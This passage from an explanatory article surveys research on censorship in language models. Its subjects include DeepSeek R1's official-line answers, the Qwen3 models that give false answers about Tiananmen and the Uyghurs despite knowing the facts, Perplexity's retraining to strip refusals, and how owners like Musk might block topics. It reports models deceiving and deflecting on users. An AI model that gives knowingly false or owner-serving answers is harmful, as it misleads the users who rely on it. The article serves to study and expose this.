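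Downloading R1 doesn't remove the censorship trained into it, however. Naseh and colleagues found the same official-line answers when they ran the published weights outside DeepSeek's service. A company that builds a product on R1 could therefore unintentionally pass on Beijing's line unless it tests for such answers.

The line doesn't necessarily pass from one model to the next, though. DeepSeek also published six smaller models that it trained on R1's output. On the same 10,030 questions, they censored at most 0.3% of their answers. The training examples were mostly about other topics, and apparently very few contained the official line.

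### What the models still know

Earlier training often persists after fine-tuning, and this seems to include facts that a developer has trained a model not to mention. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions, ten times each, on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave correct ones, so they had almost certainly learned the facts.

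When the researchers asked the censored models to judge whether their own answers were false, the models did nearly as well as an uncensored model. This suggests that uncertainty alone doesn't explain why they are only sometimes right. Further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects also made them more truthful about censored subjects. No method removed all the false answers. Casademunt and colleagues chose questions that the models answered badly, so the study can't show how common such falsehoods are. GPT-4.1 mini, an American model, produced the list of true facts, and another American model checked it.

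Perplexity, the company whose technology runs Truth Search AI, tried to remove the censorship by retraining R1, and published the result in early 2025 as R1 1776, named after the year of American independence. Naseh and colleagues report that Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. On the model's description page, *R1 1776*, Perplexity claims that the model's answers are unbiased and accurate and that its reasoning didn't suffer. eWeek gives the example of a question about how Taiwanese independence might affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. The original R1 restated China's claim to Taiwan, while R1 1776 discussed possible export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks.

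In an independent test, R1 1776 censored none of its answers to the 10,030 questions, but it wasn't always accurate. Naseh and colleagues also got uncensored answers out of the original R1, and two OpenAI judge models rated those answers more accurate than R1 1776's in 58% and 62.5% of cases. One judge flagged that R1 1776 had wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests.

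These results suggest that the original model had kept most of the facts. R1 1776 alone couldn't show this, because Perplexity's 40,000 prompts may have taught it some of those facts. A trained refusal is therefore a fairly weak barrier for an owner to rely on, since anyone with the weights and a moderate budget can remove it.

### Whether models reflect their makers

*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, which Buyl and colleagues first published in October 2024, popularised the claim that models share their makers' politics. The researchers had models describe prominent political figures in the six official UN languages, then measured how morally favourable the descriptions were. The ratings differed between models from different regions and between languages within the same model. American models differed among themselves on progressive values, and Chinese models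 divided into two groups, one focused internationally and the other domestically.

The pattern fits the title, but it could also have arisen without anyone intending it. A company in China trains on more Chinese text, and Waight and colleagues showed that scripted Chinese news can make even an American model more favourable to the Chinese government. Newer studies have partly succeeded in separating intent from the effects of training text.

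Pan and Xu compared the same models in Chinese and English. All of them refused more in Chinese, as one would expect if the training text mattered, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. On 30 less sensitive questions, Chinese and American models were much more alike, so the Chinese ones weren't just weaker or more cautious in general. ChatGLM, which came out before the 2023 rules, refused least of the Chinese models. That fits the view that regulation caused the refusals, but ChatGLM also has academic origins, and one model isn't enough to show this. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish a causal link.

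Liu and colleagues can rule out general caution because each model got the same request with different place names, but they can't tell whether the sensitivity to China came from the training text, the fine-tuning or a filter. American models also refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign country. No Chinese regulator had required those refusals. The American models may have learned that political organising in China is dangerous for the user, but the Chinese models' much higher rate needs another explanation. However, when Liu and colleagues compared refusals of harmful political and non-political requests, the difference between Chinese and American models wasn't statistically significant.

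Comparing two models from one company comes closer to isolating the developer's choices. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, so both learned from much the same pre-training text. On the 10,030 questions, V3 censored 13.4% of its answers. R1's rate of 100% is inflated because the questions were chosen for it, but a difference this large probably means that DeepSeek added most of the censorship after pre-training. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that R1 did worse than DeepSeek Chat on a test about Taiwan's sovereignty, scoring 0 out of 10 in both Chinese and English, while DeepSeek Chat scored 5 in Chinese. The paper suggests that better reasoning brings more thorough censorship, but two models are weak evidence for that, and their fine-tuning may also have differed.

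None of these designs measures intent directly, but the Chinese state has published what it wants from models, which is separate evidence of intent. There is no such evidence for most American developers, so a political difference between two American models is much weaker evidence that anyone planned it.

### What blocking can do for Trump or Musk

Blocking could stop some of the contradictions that embarrassed Trump. The 2020 election is a single, well-known subject, and a refusal trained on a few dozen examples and backed by a filter would probably catch nearly every question about it. Tariffs would be harder to block because they come up in questions about car prices, farming, inflation and the stock market. An owner who makes new claims every day would also have to keep adding to the list of blocked topics. China's standard calls for developers to update their keywords every week and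 employ people to monitor the service, which is expensive for a company the size of Trump Media.

Chinese developers also have an advantage that no American owner has. China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023, and all domestic competitors must follow the same rules, so a user who gets a refusal from one engine will probably get one from the next, whereas an American can ask another engine the same question in seconds. When America.gov stopped answering questions about the election, the refusals became a news story. xAI's short-lived instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump attracted similar attention.

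Deflections and false answers are harder to notice than refusals. Pan and Xu point out that people who already know about a subject lose little from a bad answer, while those who came to learn may not realise that anything is missing. Deflection might therefore work well for an owner who wants to keep people uninformed.

Musk advertised Grok as an AI that doesn't equivocate, and refusing to answer is the plainest way to equivocate. He wants it instead to answer any question at length and convince the reader, which requires evidence, consistent details and replies to objections. R1's official-line answers show that even a determined developer can fall far short of this. They repeat a position and often ignore the question, as with the one about Nvidia's share price. None of these studies measured whether readers believed the answers.
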